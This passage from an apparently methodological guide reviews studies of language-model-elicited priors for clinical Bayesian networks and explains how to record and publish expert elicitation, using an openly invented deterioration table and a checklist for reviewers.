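Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, compared a general model, Llama 3.3, with MedGemma, which its developers had specialised for medicine. The task was to supply priors for the number of adverse events per patient in a prostate cancer trial with 468 patients at 125 sites. The researchers tried prompts with and without details of the disease, at three temperatures, and averaged five answers each time. They scored the predictions for sites left out of the analysis, where a score closer to zero is better:

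| Prompt | Temperature | Llama 3.3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease details | 0.1 | −3.963 | −4.023 |
| No disease details | 0.5 | −3.959 | −4.133 |
| No disease details | 1.0 | −3.842 | −3.844 |
| Disease details | 0.1 | −4.063 | −4.121 |
| Disease details | 0.5 | −3.948 | −3.997 |
| Disease details | 1.0 | −3.909 | −3.971 |

An existing prior from earlier research scored −3.963. The paper states that all the language-model priors did better, but its results show that five did better, one did equally well and six did worse. Scores varied between groups of sites by 0.3 to 0.7, far more than most of the differences from the existing prior. The medical model did worse than the general one in every row, so a model labelled as medical does not necessarily give better priors.

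The paper also claims that a trial could enroll 66 fewer patients, because Llama's prior scored −4.093 with 80% of the training data and the existing prior scored −4.103 with all of it. A difference of 0.01 is much too small to justify a smaller trial.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, ran a stricter test on regression models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of factors. They compared language-model priors with the best standard priors that use no outside knowledge. The language-model priors helped on six of 18 further problems and did harm on four. On a breast cancer dataset with 20 training cases, a prior from Claude Opus 4.7 reduced prediction error, but the gain had disappeared by 80 cases. A prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the predictions worse.

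Much of the error arose because the models gave the effect of each factor on its own, not its effect with the other factors held fixed. A similar mistake could distort a CPT. If frail patients tend to wait longer for treatment, an estimate of the effect of frailty may already include some of the effect of delay.

### Larger models, longer reasoning and narrow intervals

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what share of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models had to answer each question with an estimate and a 95% interval. Nine of them could also use more or less reasoning before answering.

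Larger models were more accurate. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. It reduced GPT-5.2's median error from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.5.

The models did worst on the American health survey. Their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. For conditions that affected more than half the population, they beat a fixed guess of 50% only 58% of the time.

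Their 95% intervals contained the true value in only 9% to 44% of cases, an even larger shortfall than the one in the pandemic forecasts by human experts. Hobor and colleagues corrected this with a method called conformal prediction:

1. They took questions with known answers and divided the error of each estimate by the width of its interval.
2. They found a number, *q*, that was at least as large as about 95% of these ratios.
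3. They replaced every other interval with the estimate plus or minus *q* times the original width.

This brought most groups of intervals close to 95% coverage, but *q* was typically between 2 and 5. Suppose a model estimates 30%, with an interval of 25% to 35%. A *q* of 2 changes the interval to 10% to 50%, and a *q* of 5 changes it to 0% to 80%, which is almost no information. The paper describes the intervals as 2 to 5 times wider, but by its own formula they are 4 to 10 times wider.

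The formula needs at least 19 questions with known answers for 95% coverage, more than the 15 the paper recommends. The correction also works only if those questions resemble the rows a clinical project most needs to fill, which have no known answers and may well be harder.

None of the models in these studies was among the strongest available in December 2026, and developers have since superseded GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may well give better estimates than these scores suggest, because accuracy rose with model size. A team that plans to use one should test it on clinical questions with known answers.

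### A comparison with practitioners

A direct test would have a language model and a panel of clinicians fill in the same CPT. The closest comparison covers single probabilities. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 doctors and other practitioners had answered in an earlier survey. They ran each prompt 100 times. The table shows four of the 14 probabilities, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets:

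| Probability of disease | Reference | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before a test | 25–42% | 72% (69–78%) | 80% (75–90%) |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9% | 8% (7–8%) | 50% (30–80%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive test | 2–11% | 69% (65–70%) | 70% (50–90%) |
| Urinary infection, after a positive test | 0–8% | 90% (90–95%) | 80% (30–95%) |

GPT-4's median was closer to the reference for nine of the 14 probabilities, the practitioners' median was closer for two, and they tied on three. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is a historical result. It also reflects the practitioners as much as the model, because they were not chosen as experts on these diseases and did not receive the training an elicitation team would give.

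The last case described a patient as having a urinary infection when the patient only had harmless bacteria in the urine. Some practitioners noticed the error, but GPT-4's answers did not account for it, and at least three-quarters of its 100 answers were 90% or higher. Anyone who took the narrow spread as a sign of certainty would have put a badly wrong number in the table.

### One model sampled many times is not a panel

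Rahul and Chowdhury (2026) extended repeated sampling in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write profiles of 100 imaginary Indian patients, such as a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh, and then answer every question once as each patient. The network concerned people's intention to consult an Ayurvedic doctor about diabetes. The survey took 8,601 requests and two hours, and cost about $6. For each table entry, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest 10% of the answers and averaged the rest.

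Rahul and Chowdhury then simulated 100,000 people from the finished tables and re-estimated the tables from the simulated data. This step adds no information, because the data came from those same tables. They acknowledge that they have not validated the network against real behaviour.

Such a project uses one language model and no experts. The 100 profiles may vary the answers, but a gap or mistake in what the model learned can affect all of them. Zou and Liu found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from two companies, and that an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. By the formula for correlated experts, a correlation of 0.95 makes 20 answers equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones.

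Treating the sampled answers as separate experts can also make a prior far too strong. If each of 20 answers has an equivalent sample size of 10 and a modeller adds these sizes together, the prior counts as 200 patients and can outweigh the hospital's real data.

Agreement between different companies' models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025), on a type of brain cancer, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok agreed more closely than three human experts probably would. But *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different companies' models made identical errors on the hardest questions, perhaps because they had learned from the same text. Agreement is even weaker evidence when one model sees another's answer. In Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), *CAN LLMs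 Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, one model reviewed 12 arrows proposed by another and confirmed 10, although the paper calls the two systems independent.

A team that combines a language model's probabilities with those of clinicians should count the model as one source at most. It is best to hide the model's answers until the clinicians have written down their own.

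### Overlap between training text and test data

A model may do well in a test because its training text included the answers. Nafar and colleagues used 80 public networks and could not rule this out. Hobor and colleagues reduced the risk by asking for statistics that they had calculated from raw data and that did not appear in the published sources.

Zou and Liu replaced the names of the factors with labels such as "feature_1". Claude Opus 4.7 then returned the same neutral prior every time, so its earlier advantage had come from the names. The names could have triggered either general knowledge or memory of a famous dataset. Zou and Liu therefore also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on New York housing data that was published after its training, so the model could not have memorized it. Its prior reduced prediction error by about 6%.

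In a real project, a language model that reproduces a good published figure is useful. But if the patients behind that figure are also in the data used to update the prior, the network counts them twice. Asking the model for its sources may help reveal this overlap, provided someone checks that the sources exist and contain the figure.

### Stated probabilities and choices

A probability is easier to trust if it is consistent with the decisions the same source makes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

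In all 16 combinations of model and task, knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability helped to predict whether the patient was ill. The stated probability therefore did not capture everything the model had drawn from the case. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so the stronger models' stated probabilities were imperfect but fairly good summaries.

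The researchers also checked whether the overall risk a model gave was the weighted average of the risks it gave for separate groups of patients, as it must be. The models' overall risks usually differed from this average by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. This inconsistency doesn't show up in a Bayesian network, because the network calculates the overall risk from its tables. An easy check is to ask the language model for the overall risk too and compare its answer with the network's.

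### What to record about a language model

For the worst-case row of the invented example, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry for severe deterioration |
|---|---|
| Source | one language model; clinician B reviewed the result |
| Model | company, product and full version number |
| Date | 2 December 2026 |
| Prompts | full text, with two earlier versions and the reasons for changing them |
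| Settings | temperature 1.0; medium reasoning; web search off |
| Samples | 20 requested, 18 usable, 2 refusals |
| Raw answers | all 18, ranging from 54% to 60% |
| Calculation | rescaled each row to 100%, then took the mean: 57% |
| Human changes | clinician B saw the 57% and lowered it to 50%, with a written reason |
| Weight against patient data | equivalent sample size of 1 |

The record needs the exact model version as well as the product name, because a company can change the model behind the name. Nafar and colleagues give exact versions, such as the GPT-4o release of 20 November 2024. Once a company withdraws a version, nobody can repeat the requests, and the raw answers are the only evidence left. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* argues that it doesn't matter how the models created their priors, or even whether the priors are reproducible.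 Both would matter, though, to a critic trying to find out whether a strange number came from the model, the prompt or a typing error.

Earlier prompts matter because a modeller who rewrites a prompt until the numbers look right has partly chosen the numbers. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) states that its final prompt came from repeated refinement. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gives a good example of disclosure. It reports that GPT-4o refused one set of questions about probabilities, so the researchers added the sentence "Do not worry about getting the numbers from a specific source".

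Refusals and unusable answers can distort the results, just as blanks from clinicians can. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model at low effort gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. The model's median error on the rest was only 6%, probably because those questions were easier. The use of web search also belongs in the record, because in a small trial by the same group it significantly worsened the estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

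The entry for human changes should show whether the clinicians saw the model's number before giving their own. The brain cancer study suggests that specialists check the model's priors afterwards, which saves time but can bias their estimates towards the model's. A team can reduce this anchoring by having clinicians answer a sample of rows first and then comparing their answers with the model's.

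## Writing the elicitation record

After an elicitation, the team has to turn marked scales, notes, spreadsheets and emails into an account that someone outside the team can follow. Several published checklists can help, but none covers everything needed for a clinical network.

### What the checklists ask for

Barons and colleagues designed their questionnaire for Bayesian networks in any field. They began with eight features they considered essential for repeating a study, such as the variables, their states and the arrows. After checking how 15 papers reported these, they expanded the list to 16 and turned it into an online form with help text. Eleven people with years of experience in Bayesian networks commented on drafts in two rounds. The team added an introduction because one reviewer in the first round didn't realise that the form was about reproducibility and wrote "so I just guessed".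 In the second round, they encouraged reviewers to fill in the form for one of their own networks.

The form takes about 20 minutes, and its four parts cover general information, structure, parameters and evaluation. If the probabilities came from experts, the team reports where the paper describes the process, which protocol they used, how many experts took part and the experts' fields. The form has no question about disagreement, certainty or hours spent. Some reviewers asked for the number of workshops and for enough detail to judge the burden on experts, but the final form has no separate question for either. A team can still put this information in the comments box.

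The 2024 report by Soares and colleagues, written for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, lists 18 elements of an elicitation. They include how the experts are chosen and trained, what form the questions take, what contact the experts have with each other, how their answers are combined, and whether the answers are adjusted afterwards. A team could use the list as headings for its record. However, the list describes decisions to make, and only one line covers reporting, calling for a summary of the methods, process, conduct and results. The report discusses time and money as reasons to choose one protocol over another, but doesn't recommend that teams report how much of either they spent.

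The reference case by Bojke and colleagues is stricter. It calls for at least five experts, a record of their conflicts of interest, a distribution from each expert, and the reasons behind their judgements. The team should justify each choice of method. It may adjust answers to make them coherent, but not to reduce the differences between experts. If the main report is too short for all this, the protocol and results should go in a separate document. The reference case doesn't cover large tables, and it doesn't call for a record of the hours spent either.

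Many medical journals will expect a paper on a prediction model to follow TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for such models. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has no item on probabilities that experts supply. It mentions clinical experts as a possible source of the initial list of predictors, and it asks for the qualifications of anyone who has to interpret a predictor or an outcome subjectively. The closest item asks for "all model-building steps". A team could describe its elicitation there, but it could also answer every item without reporting how many clinicians filled in the probability tables.

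| Checklist | Experts | Method | Disagreement | Certainty | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrimi and colleagues | number | yes | how the team dealt with it | yes | yes |
| Barons and colleagues | number and fields | protocol | no | no | no |
| Soares and colleagues | selection and training | yes, in detail | method of combining answers | form of the distributions | no |
| Bojke and colleagues | at least five, with interests | yes, with reasons | yes, with an explanation | a distribution from each expert | no |
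| TRIPOD+AI | only as assessors or advisers on predictors | model building in general | no | no | no |

None of the five covers which rows of a table the clinicians answered and which a formula calculated. A record of the invented deterioration table would therefore omit the origin of 25 of its 27 rows. The five also don't cover each expert's answers before and after discussion. A clinical team could start with the list by Kyrimi and colleagues, add these two items, and fill in the questionnaire by Barons and colleagues as an index to the record.

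Two other guidelines may suit particular projects. *Reporting Guidelines for the Use of Expert Judgement in Model-Based Economic Evaluations* (Iglesias, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) gives 16 criteria for an elicitation study and 11 for a Delphi study. ACCORD, a 35-item checklist according to The Publication Plan's *Building trust* (2024), covers studies in which a panel uses a formal method to reach a consensus.

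### A completed record

The record below is for the deterioration table in the invented example, and all its numbers are invented. Two joint sessions of 90 minutes replace the separate interviews in the earlier time log. The five clinicians still spend a combined 15 hours answering and discussing questions, but total staff time falls from 94 hours to 81.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Experts | two in emergency medicine, one each in geriatrics, intensive care and infectious diseases; two hospitals |
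| Recruitment | 14 invited, 8 accepted, 5 finished |
| Interests | one helped draw the graph; one is a paid adviser to a test maker |
| Expert hours | 15 in the two sessions; 24 with training and pilots |
| Staff hours | 6 in the sessions, for a facilitator and a note-taker; 81 in all |
| Question, first session | "A very frail adult comes in with a severe infection and waits a long time for treatment. How likely is severe deterioration within 48 hours?" |
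| Question, second session | same patient; "How likely is it that this patient will die or need intensive care within 48 hours?" |
| Scale | vertical line from 0 to 100, with seven words beside it |
| Lowest-risk anchor row | mild infection, low frailty, short delay: 86.8% none, 12.8% moderate, 0.4% severe |
| Highest-risk anchor row | severe infection, high frailty, long delay: 11% none, 37% moderate, 52% severe |
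| Parent weights | infection 0.5, frailty 0.25, delay 0.25 (means of five clinicians' weights) |
| Pooling | equal-weight mean of the second answers, before calculating other rows |
| Calculated rows | 25, by InterBeta, between Beta(1, 5) and Beta(2.2, 1.2) |
| Certainty | 80% intervals; equivalent sample size of about 12 patients for severe deterioration in the highest-risk row |
| Checks | all rows add up to 100%; no reversals in 54 comparisons; two calculated rows compared with direct answers |
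| Sensitivity | for a patient with a severe infection, a long delay and unknown frailty, the panel's range of 40% to 60% gives a risk of 32% to 38% |
| Known limits | no test on patients; only two hospitals; delay probably has too much effect in mild infections |

A second table lists the individual answers. The first column of numbers gives the probability of no deterioration in the lowest-risk row, and the others give the probability of severe deterioration in the highest-risk row.

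| Clinician | Lowest risk: none | Highest risk: severe, first answer | Highest risk: severe, second answer | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 50% | 40–60% |
| B | 85% | 55% | 55% | 35–75% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 60% | 50–70% |
| D | 87% | 87% | 55% | 35–75% |
| E | 92% | 40% | 40% | 25–55% |
| Mean | 86.8% | 58% | 52% | |
| Standard deviation | 5 points | 18 points | 8 points | |

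The last limitation listed in the record came from comparing the formula's results with the panel's direct answers. For a severe infection with low frailty and a long delay, the formula gives a 22% probability of severe deterioration, and the panel's mean was 25%. For a mild infection with low frailty and a long delay, the formula gives a 73% probability of no deterioration, while the panel said 84%. The team kept the 73% because changing that row alone would have made a long delay look safer than a medium one, for which the formula gives 81%. Later improvements to the table should start with eliciting more of the rows for mild infections.

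The paper itself could print this:

> In two 90-minute sessions, five clinicians from two hospitals (two in emergency medicine and one each in geriatrics, intensive care and infectious diseases) estimated the risk of deterioration. They marked their answers on a scale with words and numbers, first alone and then again after discussion. They gave probabilities directly for the lowest-risk and highest-risk rows. We averaged their second answers with equal weights and calculated the other 25 rows with InterBeta. In the highest-risk row, the mean probability of severe deterioration was 52% (range 40% to 60%). Before discussion it was 58% (range 40% to 87%), because one clinician had used a wider definition. We have not tested the table on patients. The supplement contains every answer, interval and check.

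### "Probabilities were obtained from experts"

Many papers would replace that paragraph with the five words in the heading. Kyrimi and colleagues object to the equivalent sentence about a network's structure, that it came from experts or the literature. With only the short sentence, a reader of the invented paper has no basis for asking:

- whether an intensive care doctor, who mostly sees the worst cases, should have had a fifth of the weight
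- why one clinician's answer fell from 87% to 55%, and whether anyone else had misread the question
- whether the panel ever considered a mild infection with a long delay, or a formula supplied that row
- why the lowest answer was 40%, and whether the reason applies at the reader's own hospital
- how many new patients it would take to outweigh the panel
- whether 90 minutes was long enough, and what it would cost to do the same elsewhere.

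The reader could email the authors, but a few years later the facilitator may have moved on and the marked scales may be gone.

### Paper, supplement and repository

Few readers want the whole record, so it makes sense to publish it in layers:

| Place | Contents |
|---|---|
| Paper | the short paragraph, the graph, the range of answers for the most influential entries, the main limits |
| Supplement | the full record, the question sheets, definitions of all nodes and states, each clinician's coded answers, the complete probability tables |
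| Repository | the model file, the tables and answers as plain-text files, the script or spreadsheet that calculates rows, a version number |

The definitions should include cut-off points, such as the number of hours that counts as a long delay. The repository should contain the tables as plain text as well as in the model file, because a reader may not have the program that opens the model. When a hospital updates the network with patient data, it should save a new version and keep the old one, so that readers can tell which numbers came from the panel and which from patient data.

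Barons and colleagues tried their questionnaire on 15 papers, only three of which provided the network online. The Bayesian Network Modelling Association hosts the questionnaire and also has a public repository of networks, and Barons and colleagues plan to connect the two. TRIPOD+AI is useful at this stage even though it doesn't cover elicitation. Its expanded checklist calls for enough detail to run the model on new patients, and it advises against writing "data available upon reasonable request" without defining a reasonable request.

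Every entry in the plain-text file should have a value in the source column, such as "elicited", "calculated", "patient records", "published study" or "true by definition". For a published study, the column should include the name of the publication. Kyrimi and colleagues also ask authors to explain how they chose the studies and how far they trust the numbers.

The canine gum disease network is a good partial example. Its 19 nodes need 33,231 probabilities, far too many to discuss one by one, so *Risk assessment for canine periodontal disease using a hybrid causal Bayesian network* lists the sources and weights for each node. The list is useful for checking the text, which says in one place that nine nodes needed expert elicitation and in another that experts supplied data for eight; the list shows nine.

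The article also prints one elicited table in full, which gives the probability that an owner is aware of the dog's condition. In the table, the owner of a low-risk breed without bad breath or bleeding gums has a 48% chance of being aware if the clinical signs are "medium" but only 38% if they are "bad". The same reversal occurs in nine of the 12 combinations of the other three parent variables. The vets may have had a good reason for this, but readers can't find it in the main article, which leaves out the reasoning and confidence the vets wrote down, their individual answers and the hours they spent.

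### Length, confidentiality and exposure

A record like this need not be long. The two tables for the invented example fit on about two pages, and most of the first would be the same for every other node the panel worked on. The file of answers grows with the network, but if five clinicians separately answered all 267 rows of the elicited part of the oesophageal network, it would still be a small spreadsheet of 1,335 lines. Having the note-taker fill in the record during the sessions is also much less work than reconstructing it when a journal asks.

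Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Some reviewers who tested the questionnaire by Barons and colleagues were uneasy about being asked to identify the problem's owner and other stakeholders, partly because the answers could break promises of privacy. Replacing names with letters and job titles often isn't enough to hide who people are. In the invented example, the team's internal register describes clinician B as a geriatrician at hospital 1 with 22 years in the specialty, which is enough for any colleague to identify them.

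The published record above therefore lists the panel's specialties and interests without linking them to letters, and the team keeps the register that links them. Comments need the same care, so the published version of clinician E's remark about the nurse could replace "hospital 2" with "one of the hospitals". Without the link between specialties and letters, readers can't see whether the intensive care doctor gave the highest estimate. A journal editor or another research team could get access to the linked version under a confidentiality agreement.

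Codes do little to conceal experts' identities when the panel is very small. The two Dutch oncologists were named as co-authors of the article about their elicitation, so readers know whose numbers those are. A team with only two or three experts should ask them before the first session whether they accept being identifiable. Experts who want credit can be named in the acknowledgements, as long as the names aren't in the same order as the code letters beside the answers.

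Clinicians may also worry that a published answer, such as Clinician D's 87%, will make them look incompetent. Publishing both answers with the reason for the change protects them best, because readers can see that the question was unclear. Many panels already work with some anonymity. Soares and colleagues describe an elicitation about a myeloma treatment in which the experts saw one another's estimates without names before discussing them.

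If a panel still refuses, the team can sort the answers to each question and publish them without letters, as 40%, 50%, 55%, 55% and 60%. Readers can still check the mean and see the spread, but they can't follow one clinician's answers from row to row. Publishing only the mean protects the experts a little more, but it makes their work easier to dismiss. Forsyth and colleagues note that people often regard expert judgements as "best guesses" because the methods behind them are not transparent.

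Some clinicians might give more cautious answers, such as ones close to a published figure, if they know that others will read them. None of the checklists covers this. A team can probably do no more than tell the panel exactly what will be public and in what form.

### A procedure for reviewers

A journal reviewer, or a hospital thinking of using a network, can check an elicitation without being an expert in Bayesian networks. With a good record, the following steps should take an hour or two:

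1. Find out which tables came from experts. If the paper doesn't list a source for each table, ask for one before going further.
2. Choose the elicited table that most affects the paper's main result. The sensitivity analysis should show which one it is. If there isn't one, take the table for the main disease or outcome.
3. Read the exact question for one row and try to answer it. If you have to guess what a state means, the clinicians may have guessed differently.
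4. Check that the people who answered see such patients, and count how many of them answered that row.
5. Recalculate the row from the individual answers. In the invented example, 50, 55, 60, 55 and 40 do average 52. Then recalculate one row that the formula supplied, and see whether any expert reviewed it.
6. Look through the table for zeros and for neighbouring rows that change in an unexpected direction, and ask for the reasons.
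7. Open the model file and run a typical patient with the lowest and then the highest of the experts' answers. If the recommended treatment changes, the paper should warn its users.
8. Check whether the patients or cases used to test the network also helped to tune it, and whether the experts who judged the results had supplied the probabilities.
9. Ask for missing items by name. "Please give each expert's answer before and after discussion for the outcome table" is more likely to get a useful reply than "please describe the elicitation in more detail".
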